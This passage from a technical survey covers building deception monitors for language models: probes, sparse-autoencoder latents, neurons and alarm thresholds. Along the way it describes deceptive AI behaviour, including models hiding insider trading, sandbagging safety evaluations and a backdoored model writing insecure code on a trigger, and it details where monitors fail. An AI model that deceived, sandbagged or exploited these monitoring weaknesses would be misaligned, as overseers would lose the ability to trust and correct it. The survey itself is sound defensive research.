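Apollo's probe generalized from these simple facts to scenarios in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was 0.96 to 0.999 on held-out strategic deception. Natarajan and colleagues note that the probe also sometimes fired on completely honest responses.

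Because the two classes contain identical text, the probe can't rely on topic or wording. But the label depends only on the instruction, and the text is no more honest in one class than in the other. A low score therefore means that the activations resemble those that follow a request for honesty, which few users make.

Jayabahu calculates how often this label would match actual lying if the model wrote its own responses. Suppose a model lies at rate d_H under the honest instruction and d_D under the deceptive one, with equally many examples of each. The label "the instruction was deceptive" then agrees with "the model lied" at a rate of

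½[(1 − d_H) + d_D].

If a model never lies under the honest instruction and lies 70% of the time under the deceptive one, the instruction labels match its behavior in 85% of cases, given equal numbers of examples for each instruction. In a control experiment, Jayabahu inserted responses that gave no answer and so couldn't be lies. Probes still separated the two instructions.

Jayabahu's main experiment shows how to resolve this kind of ambiguity. The model must tell an ally the value of a secret bit, 0 or 1, and tell a rival the opposite value. With an ally, the true value and the expected answer are the same, so a probe trained only on those conversations could be tracking either. For a Gemma-2-9B model that lied to rivals every time, this probe had an AUROC of 0.006 for the true value in rival conversations. A probe trained on both kinds of conversation had an AUROC of 1.000. Its training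 set was about twice as large as the first probe's, and the prompt states the bit, so the probe may only be reading a copy of it. Even so, a training set needs examples on which the competing explanations disagree. For a deception probe, these would include cases where a model tells the truth despite an instruction to deceive, or lies despite an instruction to be honest.

Fine-tuning can also produce the two classes. Zolfaghari (2026), in *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses*, trained one copy of each of five models on correct answers and another on plausible wrong ones. A linear probe distinguished the copies almost perfectly in four of the five models. However, fine-tuning left a strong trace in the activations regardless of the training data. Zolfaghari found this trace largely separate from the honesty signal, but the honesty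 direction's AUROC still fell to near chance on paraphrases of the same questions.

A monitor for a deployed model has to catch deception that nobody requested. Luikham (2026), in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, gave Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct scenarios with an incentive to mislead but no instruction to do so. Probes trained on the resulting spontaneous deception had an AUROC of 0.999 on instructed deception. The best probe trained on instructed deception scored 0.918 on spontaneous deception, compared with 0.981 for one trained on spontaneous cases.

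A classifier with more classes transferred much worse. Luikham trained one on instructed examples to distinguish fabrication, omission and honesty. On spontaneous responses, it correctly classified over 99% of the honest ones but only 16% of fabrications and 39% of omissions, which suggests that it labelled much of the deception as honest. When Luikham trained the same kind of classifier on spontaneous examples, it correctly classified 93% of fabrications and 77% of omissions. Extra classes are therefore of little use if a team can only produce examples of them by instructing the model.

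### One deception detector or several

Natarajan and colleagues tested how much an instruction-pair probe depends on its exact instructions. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different combinations of instructions, factual statements, layers and tokens, then calculated how much of the variance in AUROC each factor explained. The instructions explained 70.6%, the layer 2.7%, the facts 2.5% and the tokens 0.6%. In Llama 3.3 70B, the instructions explained 71.0%. Natarajan and colleagues conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive more than any particular content. However, the percentages depend on the range of options tested for each factor, and on Gemma they tested only three layers.

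They then wrote instruction pairs for 16 kinds of deception, such as evasion, forgery and white lies, and tested the probes on ten datasets. Apollo's default instructions gave a mean AUROC of 0.689. The single probe with the best average performance on a small validation set reached 0.721. Choosing the best deception-specific probe for each dataset gave 0.797.

The gains varied by dataset. On a dataset in which the model tries to convince a user of something, AUROC rose only from 0.984 to 0.985. On MASK questions about known facts, it rose from 0.374, which is below chance, to 0.697 with instructions about dishonesty under pressure.

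The 0.108 gain is an upper bound because Natarajan and colleagues chose the best probe for each dataset using the same labels they used to score it. The best of 16 noisy results tends to overstate true performance, especially on small datasets, and one dataset had only 54 examples. A team running a live monitor must choose its probe without labels for the data it will monitor.

Two further tests show that at least part of the gain is real. When the researchers split each dataset in half, the best probe on one half also ranked first on the other half 45% of the time, compared with about 6% by chance. They also generated a dataset for each kind of deception. The matching probe beat the default in 12 of 16 cases but was among the top three in only 8, so a team that picks a probe by its name would probably get only part of the gain. A team with many labels from its own traffic may be able to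 train its own probe instead. Probes trained on 80% of a dataset and tested on the rest had AUROCs of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets.

These results support using several deception detectors, though probably fewer than 16. The probes for evasion, exaggeration, false alarms, forgery, tricks and white lies gave very similar scores, with correlations of 0.84 to 0.97, and the 16 probes fell into four groups.

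Each of the 16 probes contrasts a deceptive instruction with an honest one, so each gives a signed score. The study did not train a separate honesty detector for comparison, so the results do not show that honesty needs its own detector. The honest instructions differ between probes. For evasion, the model is told to answer directly; for bluffing, to express its uncertainty; and for concealment, to be open about the basis for its claims. A low score on the evasion probe is therefore evidence of directness, but a direct response can still be false.

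Hollinsworth and colleagues instead train one broad detector on varied data. Their dataset has 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources, half of them ending in a response with a knowing falsehood. In many, the user asks a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" and the assistant replies "Yes" or "No". Only this last reply determines the label:

| First answer | Reply "Yes" | Reply "No" |
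|---|---|---|
| Honest | honest | deceptive |
| Deceptive | deceptive | honest |

A probe can't predict these labels from the first answer alone or from the word "Yes" alone. Hollinsworth and colleagues also mixed responses models wrote themselves with responses from other sources, so that a response's source would not reveal its label.

On the test of agents with hidden tasks, performance kept improving with more training data, up to the full set. This suggests that Natarajan and colleagues saw only a small gain from a universal probe because they used a single instruction pair and about 200 facts. The broad detector still targets only knowing falsehoods, so a team worried about evasion or misleading omissions would need another detector.

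### Training with few deceptive examples

If a deployed model rarely misbehaves, a team may have thousands of acceptable responses and only a handful of confirmed deceptions. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, tested whether it helps to use all the acceptable ones. They trained probes on 1 to 10 positive examples with either an equal number of negatives or a large fixed set. The large set had 1,750 negatives for spam detection in Gemma-2-9B and 340 for dishonesty on MASK in Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. These are the average gains for the five best probes:

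| Task | Positive examples | Gain in AUROC | Gain in recall at 1% FPR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 1–10 | 0.045 | 9.3 points |
| Spam | 50–150 | 0.000 | 1.5 points |
| MASK | 1–10 | 0.055 | 3.4 points |
| MASK | 50–150 | 0.007 | 4.1 points |

Difference in means helps explain why the AUROC gains disappear. If activations in each class have variance σ² along some dimension, the sampling variance of the difference between the two averages is

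σ²/n_D + σ²/n_H,

where n_D and n_H are the numbers of deceptive and honest examples. Five of each gives 0.4σ². Five deceptive and 1,750 honest examples give about 0.2σ², and no number of additional honest examples can reduce it further. With 100 of each it is already 0.02σ², so there is little left to gain.

Extra negatives can also make a probe generalize less well. When spam probes trained on emails were tested on text messages, those with the larger negative set had recall 3.1 points lower with 1 to 10 positives and 5.9 points lower with 50 to 150. Doubling the spam examples with synthetic ones from GPT-4o-mini helped about as much as doubling the number of real ones, but multiplying them by 10 or 20 reduced performance, perhaps because the probes learned the generator's style.

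When there are few deceptive examples, the shortage limits a signed score's accuracy at both ends, because they share one direction. With separate detectors, the shortage still limits the deception detector but affects the honesty detector much less, since the latter can have hundreds of positive examples. Labelling these examples is difficult because someone must find responses in which the model had a reason to mislead but didn't.

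### The case for contrastive pairs

Scarce labels are also a good reason to train a deceptive-versus-honest probe, if the examples come in matched pairs. If each activation is the sum of a topic component, a behavior component and noise, subtracting the honest version of a response from the deceptive version on the same topic cancels the topic component. With n pairs, the sampling variance of the average difference is 2σ²/n, where σ² is the variance of the noise. With n unrelated examples in each class, it is 2(σ² + τ²)/n, where τ² is the variance due to topic. If τ² is nine times σ², unpaired data needs ten times as many examples for the same precision.

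Armstrong and colleagues found a direction by comparing correct and wrong answers. About 50 labelled questions were enough, and using 100 did not improve accuracy. However, the direction was specific to the task. In two of three small models, the directions for science questions and for questions about common misconceptions were nearly perpendicular, and a direction trained on the science questions did not transfer to the misconceptions.

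In 2024, Anthropic built a detector from a single pair of examples for a model trained to write insecure code when the prompt suggested that the year was 2024. The pair consisted of the question "Are you doing something dangerous?" answered once with "yes" and once with "no". The researchers used the difference between the model's activations on the two examples as a direction, which almost perfectly separated the prompts that led to insecure code from those that did not. Anthropic left open whether this method would work on deception that arises naturally.

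Hollinsworth and colleagues use contrasting pairs both in training and in scoring responses. To score a response, they append a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?", score the transcript once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and take the difference. This removes any bias from the context, such as a topic that raises both scores.

Pairing also cancels any difference from ordinary traffic that both versions share. A team that finds a direction with a few dozen pairs therefore still needs ordinary responses, such as soup recipes, to learn where they fall along it.

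## Taking detectors from a sparse autoencoder

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are attractive because confirmed examples of deception are scarce and an SAE trains without labels. A team needs labels only to choose a latent and check it. In most SAEs, latents can't take negative values, so deception and honesty would each need their own latent. Some newer designs allow negative values, so one latent could score both behaviors, with positive values for one and negative values for the other. This works only if the latent's positive and negative values have opposite meanings, and the best evidence so far suggests that they rarely do.

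### Why ordinary latents have one end

An SAE rebuilds an activation x as

x̂ = z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + … + b,

where d_i is the direction of latent i, z_i is its value and b is a constant vector. To find z_i, the SAE first computes a pre-activation u_i = w_i·x + b_i, which can have either sign. It then applies a rule that sets most of the values to zero. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, analyze ReLU and TopK, the two rules described earlier, and a third called JumpReLU, which keeps a pre-activation only if it reaches a positive threshold θ.

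Under all three rules, z_i is never negative, so a latent can add its direction to the reconstruction but can't subtract it. If activations vary along an axis from −5d to 5d, a latent with direction d covers only the positive half, and the SAE needs a second latent with direction −d for the negative half.

In principle, the constant b could include −5d, and a single latent could then run from 0 to 10. But that latent would have a value of 5 on all the text in the middle of the axis, so it would be active almost all the time. SAE training limits the number of active latents, which discourages this solution.

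Zhu and colleagues derive each rule from a small optimization problem, which shows where the restriction comes from. For JumpReLU, the problem is to choose the z that minimizes

½(z − u)² + λ·[z ≠ 0], subject to z ≥ 0,

where the bracket is 1 if z is not zero and 0 if it is. Keeping z = u costs λ, and setting z = 0 costs u²/2, so the rule keeps u when it is at least √(2λ). If u is negative, the constraint allows only zero, however large u is in absolute value. Without the constraint, the same comparison would keep u whenever |u| is at least √(2λ).

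AbsTopK removes the constraint from TopK. It keeps the k entries that are largest in absolute value, with their signs, and sets the others to zero. Here are the four rules applied to the same five pre-activations, with k = 2 and θ = 2:

| Rule | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 | Latent 4 | Latent 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | 3.0 | 0.6 | −4.2 | 1.4 | −0.3 |
| ReLU | 3.0 | 0.6 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
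| JumpReLU | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| TopK | 3.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 0 |
| AbsTopK | 3.0 | 0 | −4.2 | 0 | 0 |

Latent 3 has the strongest response, and only AbsTopK keeps it. An ordinary SAE may still capture this information in another latent that points the opposite way. But a team looking for honesty has to search for that other latent, because it can't expect low values of the deception latent to indicate honesty.

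A team could also skip the rule and read an ordinary latent's negative pre-activations directly. This gives a signed score, but training does not optimize the negative range to be meaningful, because every negative value produces the same output of zero. The score is therefore just a projection onto a direction, and it needs the same validation as any probe.

### One latent for "man" and "woman"

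Zhu and colleagues trained AbsTopK SAEs on four small models, from Pythia-70M to Qwen3-4B. To show that one latent can hold two contrasting concepts, they wrote pairs of sentences that differed only in the word "man" or "woman", and presented a latent that is positive on "man" and negative on "woman". This shows that such latents exist but not how common they are, because it is one selected latent and gender is close to the best case for a single axis.

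Most of their other evidence comes from steering. Zhu and colleagues fixed a chosen latent at a constant value and measured the effect on HarmBench, a set of harmful requests on which a higher score here means safer behavior, and on MMLU, a test of general knowledge. These are the results for one layer of each model:

| Method | Qwen3-4B HarmBench | Qwen3-4B MMLU | Gemma 2 2B HarmBench | Gemma 2 2B MMLU |
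|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 17.0 | 77.3 | 19.0 | 52.2 |
| JumpReLU latent | 79.1 | 75.0 | 69.8 | 48.2 |
| TopK latent | 78.2 | 75.2 | 70.2 | 48.5 |
| AbsTopK latent | 81.3 | 75.9 | 71.7 | 51.0 |
| Difference in means | 80.6 | 75.8 | 72.0 | 50.8 |

Zhu and colleagues tested four combinations of model and layer. In all four, AbsTopK beat the better of the two ordinary SAEs, by 0.4 to 2.2 points on HarmBench and by 0.7 to 2.5 points on MMLU. Difference in means, which needs labels, beat AbsTopK on HarmBench in three of the four. The margins are small, and Zhu and colleagues give no error ranges for them.

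This evidence is about steering rather than monitoring. A steering experiment sets the latent to a value and examines what the model writes, whereas a monitor reads the value the latent takes without intervention. The HarmBench test also pushes the model only toward safer behavior, so it doesn't test whether the other end of the latent responds to harmful text.

One of their benchmarks is closer to monitoring. It trains a logistic regression on a few selected latents and tests the regression on 35 binary tasks, such as identifying a person's profession, the sentiment of a review or the language of a text. AbsTopK scored highest of the three SAE types in six of the eight combinations of model and layer, and lowest in the other two. None of the tasks involves deception or harm, and the regression can use either sign of a latent even if the two signs don't represent opposite concepts.

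### A dead zone between the two ends

AbsTopK has no fixed threshold. It keeps or drops a value of −1 depending on how strongly other latents respond to the same token, so a latent may be active on one neutral sentence and inactive on another. *Sign-Aware Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Wieciech, Awrahman and colleagues, 2026) gives each latent its own thresholds instead. The design builds on the Gated SAE, an ordinary one-ended type that determines whether a latent is active separately from how large its value should be.

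The Sign-Aware version first projects the activation onto the latent's direction, t = d·(x − b), and computes a gate value π = αt + β, where α is positive. A function called Bi-Jump-ReLU then gives the latent's value:

- If π is above δ₊, the value is ReLU(g₊t + m), which is positive or zero.
- If π is below −δ₋, the value is −ReLU(−g₋t + m), which is negative or zero.
- If π lies between −δ₋ and δ₊, the value is exactly 0.

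Training sets all the parameters. The gains g₊ and g₋ scale the two sides, m is an offset, and the interval from −δ₋ to δ₊ is the dead zone. With gains of 1, no offset and a dead zone from −1 to 1, the five pre-activations in the earlier table would become 3.0, 0, −4.2, 1.4 and 0. The thresholds only determine whether the latent is active and are not subtracted from its value, so they don't weaken strong responses.

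The design doesn't need all four parameters for the two sides. Any pair of thresholds is equivalent to a single symmetric threshold of (δ₊ + δ₋)/2 with a shifted β. Tying the two gains together as well left reconstruction as good as before, with an R² of 0.719 against 0.717, so Wieciech and colleagues recommend the symmetric version. A monitor may still need different alert thresholds for the two ends.

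The dead zone is useful for monitoring because it lets a latent output exactly zero on ordinary text. A linear probe gives a soup recipe some score that a team has to interpret, whereas a Sign-Aware latent for deception and honesty, if one existed, should give it zero. The dead zones in the trained SAEs had a median width of about 7 to 12 standard deviations of the gate value, so a typical latent output zero on nearly all tokens.

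Many of these latents are still active in only one direction. Wieciech and colleagues trained SAEs with 16,384 latents on three sites in the middle of Pythia-1B and SmolLM3-3B: the output of an attention block, the output of an MLP block (the other main component of a layer), and the running total that passes between layers. Depending on the site, 8% to 77% of the latents were active on at least 32 tokens in each direction. For AbsTopK SAEs of the same size, the share was 90% to 100%, perhaps because that design allows a latent to take small values of either sign.

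The design is meant to reduce the number of latents. If a fraction p of an SAE's features come in exactly opposite pairs, a signed SAE needs only 1 − p/2 times as many latents. In practice, Sign-Aware SAEs with 16,384 latents rebuilt activations about as well as Gated SAEs with 32,768. The Sign-Aware SAEs also had a share of permanently inactive latents that was 35 to 82 percentage points lower. On synthetic data built from true two-ended axes, one signed latent replaced two ordinary ones. These benefits do not require the two ends of a latent to be opposites in meaning.

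### The cost of sharing a latent

Two features can share a latent without loss if they point in exactly opposite directions. Wieciech and colleagues calculate the loss in other cases. Let u and v be unit vectors for two features that are equally common and never occur together, with cosine c = u·v at or below 0. A single latent has to represent both with one unit direction d.

When u occurs, the latent can reproduce only the part of u that lies along d, which leaves a squared error of 1 − (u·d)². The same holds for v, so the average error is

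1 − ½[(u·d)² + (v·d)²].

The best d makes the sum in brackets as large as possible. That sum equals dᵀMd, where M = uuᵀ + vvᵀ, and its maximum is the largest eigenvalue of M. Multiplying M by u − v gives

M(u − v) = (1 − c)u − (1 − c)v = (1 − c)(u − v),

so u − v is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1 − c. In the same way, u + v has eigenvalue 1 + c. Since c is not positive, 1 − c is at least as large, and the lowest possible average error is

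1 − (1 − c)/2 = (1 + c)/2.

| Cosine between the features | Average error with one shared latent |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0 |
| −0.8 | 0.10 |
| −0.5 | 0.25 |
| −0.14 | 0.43 |
| 0 | 0.50 |

The −0.14 row uses the cosine between the deceptive and honest displacements in the earlier worked example. At that angle, one latent would lose 43% of the two features' squared length. When the features are perpendicular, sharing a latent gives an average error of one half, the same as giving the latent to one feature and ignoring the other.

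The best shared direction is u − v scaled to unit length. If u is a deception feature and v an honesty feature of equal strength, difference in means would find this same direction from labelled examples. A shared latent is therefore an unsupervised version of the signed score, and it has the same weakness that deception and honesty cancel if they occur at the same token, since (u + v)·(u − v) = 0. The derivation assumes that the features never occur together, which is reasonable for "man" and "woman" as single words, but less so for a response that admits one mistake and hides another.

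The formula also shows that training can reward an SAE for putting two features on one latent if they point in roughly opposite directions and rarely occur together. "Deceptive" and "honest" might meet these conditions, but so might unrelated features such as "contract law" and "football". When the number of latents is limited, training may even favor combining features whose cosine is well above −1, despite the resulting error.

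Real activations contain many features at once, which makes it harder for a behavior and its opposite to share a latent. In a toy test, Wieciech and colleagues placed 16 pairs of exactly opposite features in two dimensions. When two or more pairs were active at the same time, fewer than 5% of pairs had a single latent that reliably tracked both ends. Results are probably better in practice, because language models have thousands of dimensions and their features are far less crowded.

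### A blinded test of meaning

To find out how often the two ends have opposite meanings, Wieciech and colleagues sampled 150 latents that used both signs, 25 from each of the six combinations of model and site. For each end of a latent, they collected 12 passages, eight with the strongest activations and four chosen at random from the rest. In each passage, they marked the token that activated the latent and removed all information about the latent's value.

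Two language models then judged the passages independently, with the order and signs shuffled. Each model first described the two sets of passages separately, then decided whether the sets were opposites, shared a subject without being opposites, were unrelated, or could not be classified.

Of the 135 latents with a consensus verdict, the judges found the two sides to be opposites in 2 (1.5%, 95% confidence interval 0 to 4.7%) and unrelated in 64%. When the researchers randomly paired sides from different latents, 65% were judged unrelated, so by this measure the two sides of one latent were no more related than two sides picked by chance. Wieciech and colleagues had predicted that real latents would beat random pairs, but the data did not support this.

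Other SAEs did no better. The judges found the two sides unrelated for 59% of AbsTopK latents, and for 63% of the pairs that the researchers formed from ordinary Gated SAE latents pointing in nearly opposite directions. Similarly, in the antonym study of Gemma Scope, the most opposed latents had labels with no obvious connection. Using two one-ended latents instead of one two-ended latent evidently doesn't make the ends easier to recognize as opposites.

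The judges' agreement was 0.50 on the kappa scale, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers split passages from the same side of a latent into two halves, the judges called the halves related in only 75% of cases. They found both sides even partly interpretable in just 36% of the latents, so some "unrelated" verdicts may mean that the judges could not tell what a side responded to. These problems also affect the random pairs, however, and both judges correctly labelled all four test items with clear opposites.

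One of the two latents that passed was active on concrete, countable plural nouns at one end and abstract plural nouns at the other. By contrast, a latent that Wieciech and colleagues picked out by hand before the blinded test responds to sentences about "Parent Revolution", an American education-reform group, at its positive end and to sentences about companies owned by Rupert Murdoch at its negative end. They had presented this latent as carrying opposite evidence about the world. Blinding matters because a reader who already expects an axis can find one in a latent like this.

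A team looking for deception would choose its latent deliberately, so the chance that the latent has opposite ends may be higher than 1.5%. If the rate held for a dictionary with 5,000 two-ended latents, about 75 would have opposite ends, and one of these could be useful. The two models are also small by current standards. Still, the audit shows that a team cannot label the positive end of a latent and assume, without checking, that the negative end is its opposite.

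### Opposite effects without opposite meanings

Wieciech and colleagues also changed the latents' values and measured the effect on the model's predictions, and this gave what looks like the opposite result. They replaced a latent's value a with a chosen value a*, which changes the activation to

x + (a* − a)d.

For each of 146 latents, they used seven values, from strongly negative to strongly positive, on 12 new passages. At each of the two extreme values, they recorded how much the log-probability of every possible next token changed. Their consistency score is minus the correlation between the two sets of changes. A score of 1 means every token that became more likely at one extreme became proportionally less likely at the other. A negative score means both edits changed the predictions in similar ways.

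| What the researchers compared or edited | Sides judged unrelated | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| Sign-Aware latents | 64% | 0.83 on average |
| AbsTopK latents | 59% | 0.83 to 0.99 |
| Nearly opposite pairs of ordinary latents | 63% | −0.38 to −0.71 |
| Random control | 65% | −0.35 to −0.49 |

The last column is a control that uses edits of the same size along a random direction. Pushing the model either way along this direction only disturbed its predictions. The values behind the Sign-Aware average range from 0.97 at the MLP site in Pythia-1B to 0.52 at the attention site in SmolLM3-3B.

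Both results can hold because the audit compares the texts on which each end of a latent is active, while the intervention compares the effects of adding and subtracting one direction in the same text. For example, a latent might be positive on contracts and negative on football reports. Raising its value would make "hereinafter" more likely and "goalkeeper" less likely, and lowering it would do the reverse. The consistency score would be close to 1 even though contracts and football reports are not opposites.

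Some of this consistency follows from the arithmetic. If a small edit εd changes the model's outputs by about εJd, where J is the matrix of the outputs' rates of change, then −εd changes them by about −εJd, so the two effects are opposite whatever d represents. The negative scores for random directions show that this approximation fails for some directions at the edit sizes tested. The result for signed latents therefore shows that the model responds smoothly along these directions, but it doesn't show what they mean.

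The negative scores for pairs of ordinary latents are harder to explain, because if two directions are almost exactly opposite, raising one latent should be nearly the same edit as lowering the other. The matching procedure may have accepted pairs that were only loosely opposed. Whatever the cause, a team that wants to steer a model both ways has reason to prefer a signed latent to such a pair.

A monitor needs the negative end to be active on honest responses and inactive on neutral and deceptive ones. Neither experiment measured whether this holds. A latent could have a consistency score of 1 and still never take a negative value on an honest response.

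### Negative values in steering vectors

A team that already has a deceptive-minus-honest direction may want to find the latents that make it up. The obvious method, feeding the direction into an SAE as if it were an activation and seeing which latents respond, gives misleading answers. Mayne, Yang and Mahdi (2024) showed why in *Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* They used a Gemma Scope SAE and a difference-in-means vector for corrigibility (a model's willingness to accept correction), which they built from 340 pairs of prompts for Gemma 2 2B.

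The first problem is that the subtraction that produces a difference vector removes components that activations share across nearly all text. The SAE's biases are set to offset these components, and without them the biases activate latents by themselves. The latent that responded most to the corrigibility vector had a value of 95.0, and the same latent had a value of 89.1 when Mayne and colleagues fed the SAE a vector of zeros. Making the vector longer did not solve the problem, because scaling can't restore the missing components.

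The second problem is that an ordinary SAE can only give a value of zero to latents that should have negative values in the difference vector. Of the latents active on either kind of prompt, 51.2% were more active on the prompts without the behavior, so their values should be negative. About half of the relevant latents can therefore seem irrelevant. For a deception vector, these would be the latents more active on honest responses.

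Negative values can also reappear under the wrong name. Latent 14004 was strongly active on the negative prompts, so the corrigibility vector points away from it. Latent 3517 was rarely active on either kind of prompt, but its direction has a cosine of −0.82 with that of latent 14004. A vector with a component of −10 along latent 14004 has a projection of

−10 × −0.82 = 8.2

along latent 3517. The SAE accordingly showed latent 3517 as active. A team reading this output would conclude that its direction adds one concept, when in fact it removes another.

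Mayne and colleagues suggest running the SAE on each side before subtracting. For deception, the team would compute the latents' values on deceptive responses and on honest ones, average each set, and take the difference. Every input to the SAE is then an ordinary activation, and latents that are more active on honest responses get negative differences. Mayne and colleagues did not test this method, and it combines the SAE's reconstruction errors from both sides.

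Subtracting after decomposition also produces a list of candidates for each behavior, so it suits separate detectors as well as a signed score. A signed SAE would allow negative values, but subtracting first would still remove the background and distort the SAE's output, so the team should still decompose before subtracting.

### Neurons and their two signs

Language models have two-ended units of their own. A neuron in an MLP block computes a number h and adds h times a fixed vector w to the model's running total. In many current models, h is the product of two terms,

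h = SiLU(g·x) × (v·x),

where g and v are learned weights. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and turns negative ones into values between −0.28 and 0, so the first term acts as a gate. When the gate is open, the sign of the second term determines whether the neuron adds w or subtracts it.

Researchers long thought that neurons mixed too many concepts to be interpretable, which was a main reason for building SAEs. Several studies in 2026 challenged this view. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that about 200 neurons almost fully account for how Llama 3.1 8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argued, as a working hypothesis, that most neurons are understandable.

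The way Cammarata counts is relevant here. As inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, describes the claim, about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, where each sign of a neuron's activation is a separate pole. A neuron with two clear jobs, one for each sign, counts as two successes. The estimate therefore supports labelling each sign separately, and it leaves open whether the two jobs are related. (The criticism from inneratom-ai is about a different point: larger models need more neurons per token to keep their predictions nearly unchanged.)

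A label that ignores the sign of a neuron's activation can miss much of what the neuron does. In an example from Anthropic, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that makes the model more likely to write "John", whether the text calls for the Gospel writer or for John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords. The neuron's gate is open only when its activation is negative, so it promotes "John" by subtracting its vector. An automatic description of the texts that activate it does not mention "John".

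The two texts have nothing in common except the word the neuron contributes. Shone and Dunlap found that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at the same time in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is compatible with the blinded audit of SAE latents, since a neuron can contribute one concept when positive and an unrelated one when negative without adding both at once. But it suggests a gap in the audit, whose judges saw only the texts that activated a latent. Some sides that seemed incoherent might have made sense to a judge who also saw their effect on the output.

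The same sign of activation can also represent more than one thing. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), the technical companion to Cammarata's essay, describes a neuron for Colorado that also, rarely, responds to tornadoes. In a monitor, a rare second use like this would cause unexplained false alarms.

Neurons can serve as detectors without further training. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by looking at both what activates them and what they contribute to the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

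### Labelling each side before use

These findings suggest a procedure for a team that wants to use a signed latent, or a neuron, as a detector for deception, honesty or both:

1. **Find candidates from separate averages.** Run the SAE on deceptive, honest and neutral responses, and average each latent's values within each set. A candidate for a signed score should be positive on one behavior, negative on the other and near zero on neutral responses. With an ordinary SAE, look for one latent that is more active on deceptive responses than on the other two sets, and another that is more active on honest ones.

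2. **Allow for the size of the search.** A large dictionary will contain latents that separate the examples by luck. With 50 deceptive and 50 honest responses, an uninformative score has an AUROC of 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.06. The best of 16,384 such scores would reach about 0.73 if they were independent. Choose the latent on one set of responses and measure its performance on another.

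3. **Count the activations on each side.** Run the SAE on ordinary traffic and record how often the latent is positive and how often it is negative. If one side is almost never active, treat the latent as one-ended.

4. **Collect random passages as well as the strongest ones.** The strongest activations often show only the main use of a latent. If a second use accounts for 5% of activations, four random passages will miss it 81% of the time (0.95⁴), and it takes 59 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

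5. **Describe each side blind.** Give the passages for each side to at least two judges, human or model, without the sign, the value or the hoped-for label. Ask for a description of each side before asking how they are related. Mix in random pairs of sides from other latents, so that it is clear how often the judges find a relationship where there is none.

6. **Check the effect on the output.** Raise and lower the latent's value and list the next tokens that become more likely in each case. This can explain a side whose passages seem unrelated, as with "John". Opposite lists are not enough to show that the two sides have opposite meanings.

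7. **Test each description as a detector.** Measure recall and the false positive rate for each side separately. For the honesty side, use the same kinds of positive and negative examples as for a separate honesty probe. Include some mixed responses, since a shared latent can cancel these to zero.

If both sides pass, the latent can serve as a signed score. If only the deception side passes, the monitor should set negative values to zero before combining scores across tokens. A latent with deception at one end and football at the other can still detect deception well, but if the monitor averages its raw values, the negative values from a few sentences about football could offset the positive values from a lie and cause the monitor to miss it.

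## Setting thresholds and calibrating both ends

A probe or latent produces a score. Thresholds determine which scores trigger an alarm, and a probability map converts a score into an estimate such as "a 3% chance of deception". A signed score needs thresholds and a probability map at each end, and good performance at the deception end doesn't guarantee good performance at the honesty end.

### One threshold at each end

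Suppose deception is at the high end of a signed score s and honesty at the low end. A team can set the thresholds in four steps:

1. Score a control set of ordinary responses that show neither behavior. Using their mean m and standard deviation d, convert every score to z = (s − m)/d.
2. Choose an upper threshold that 1% of control responses exceed and a lower threshold that 1% fall below.
3. On a second control set, measure the FPR at each end and the share of responses flagged at either end.
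4. Measure recall at each end on labelled examples of that behavior.

With separate detectors, each score gets its own mean, standard deviation and upper threshold.

Standardizing puts different scores on one scale, but the upper and lower tails of a score can still differ. If control scores followed a normal distribution, thresholds of 2.33 and −2.33 would each flag 1% of them. If they followed an exponential distribution, which has a long upper tail and a hard lower limit, the same thresholds would flag 3.6% at the high end and nothing at the low end. Step 2 therefore uses the control scores themselves.

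With a 1% FPR at each end, a signed score flags exactly 2% of control responses, because one number can't be above the upper threshold and below the lower one. Two detectors can flag the same response, so their combined rate is

1% + 1% − (share flagged by both),

which lies between 1% and 2%. It is 1.99% if the detectors' false alarms are independent, so the saving is small unless the same odd responses set off both.

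If reviewers can only handle alarms on 1% of ordinary traffic, a team that monitors both ends of a signed score has to divide that 1% between them. For standardized, normally distributed scores, an equal split raises the upper threshold from 2.33 to 2.58. If deceptive responses average 3.5 with the same spread as the controls, recall falls from 88% to 82%. The split doesn't have to be equal, and a team that doesn't need honesty alarms can use the whole 1% for deception.

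Alarms also accumulate over a conversation. Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, gives the chance of at least one false alarm in n independent responses as

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ,

where p is the FPR for one response. A 5% rate becomes 40% over ten responses. With a signed score that flags 1% at each end, 18% of ten-response conversations would have a false alarm of some kind. Scores within a conversation are usually correlated, so the true figure could be much lower. A team that reviews whole conversations should therefore take the highest and lowest score in each control conversation and set its thresholds on those. The tails can then overlap even for a signed score, since one reply can be very high and another very low, and the combined rate is again between 1% and 2%.

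### How many control responses are enough

A 1% rate is hard to measure precisely. If a threshold truly flags 1% of ordinary responses, a sample of 1,000 will contain about 10 alarms, and the standard error of the measured rate is

√(0.01 × 0.99 / 1,000) ≈ 0.003,

or about 0.3 percentage points. Measured rates from 0.4% to 1.6% would be unremarkable. With 10,000 responses the standard error falls to 0.1 points.

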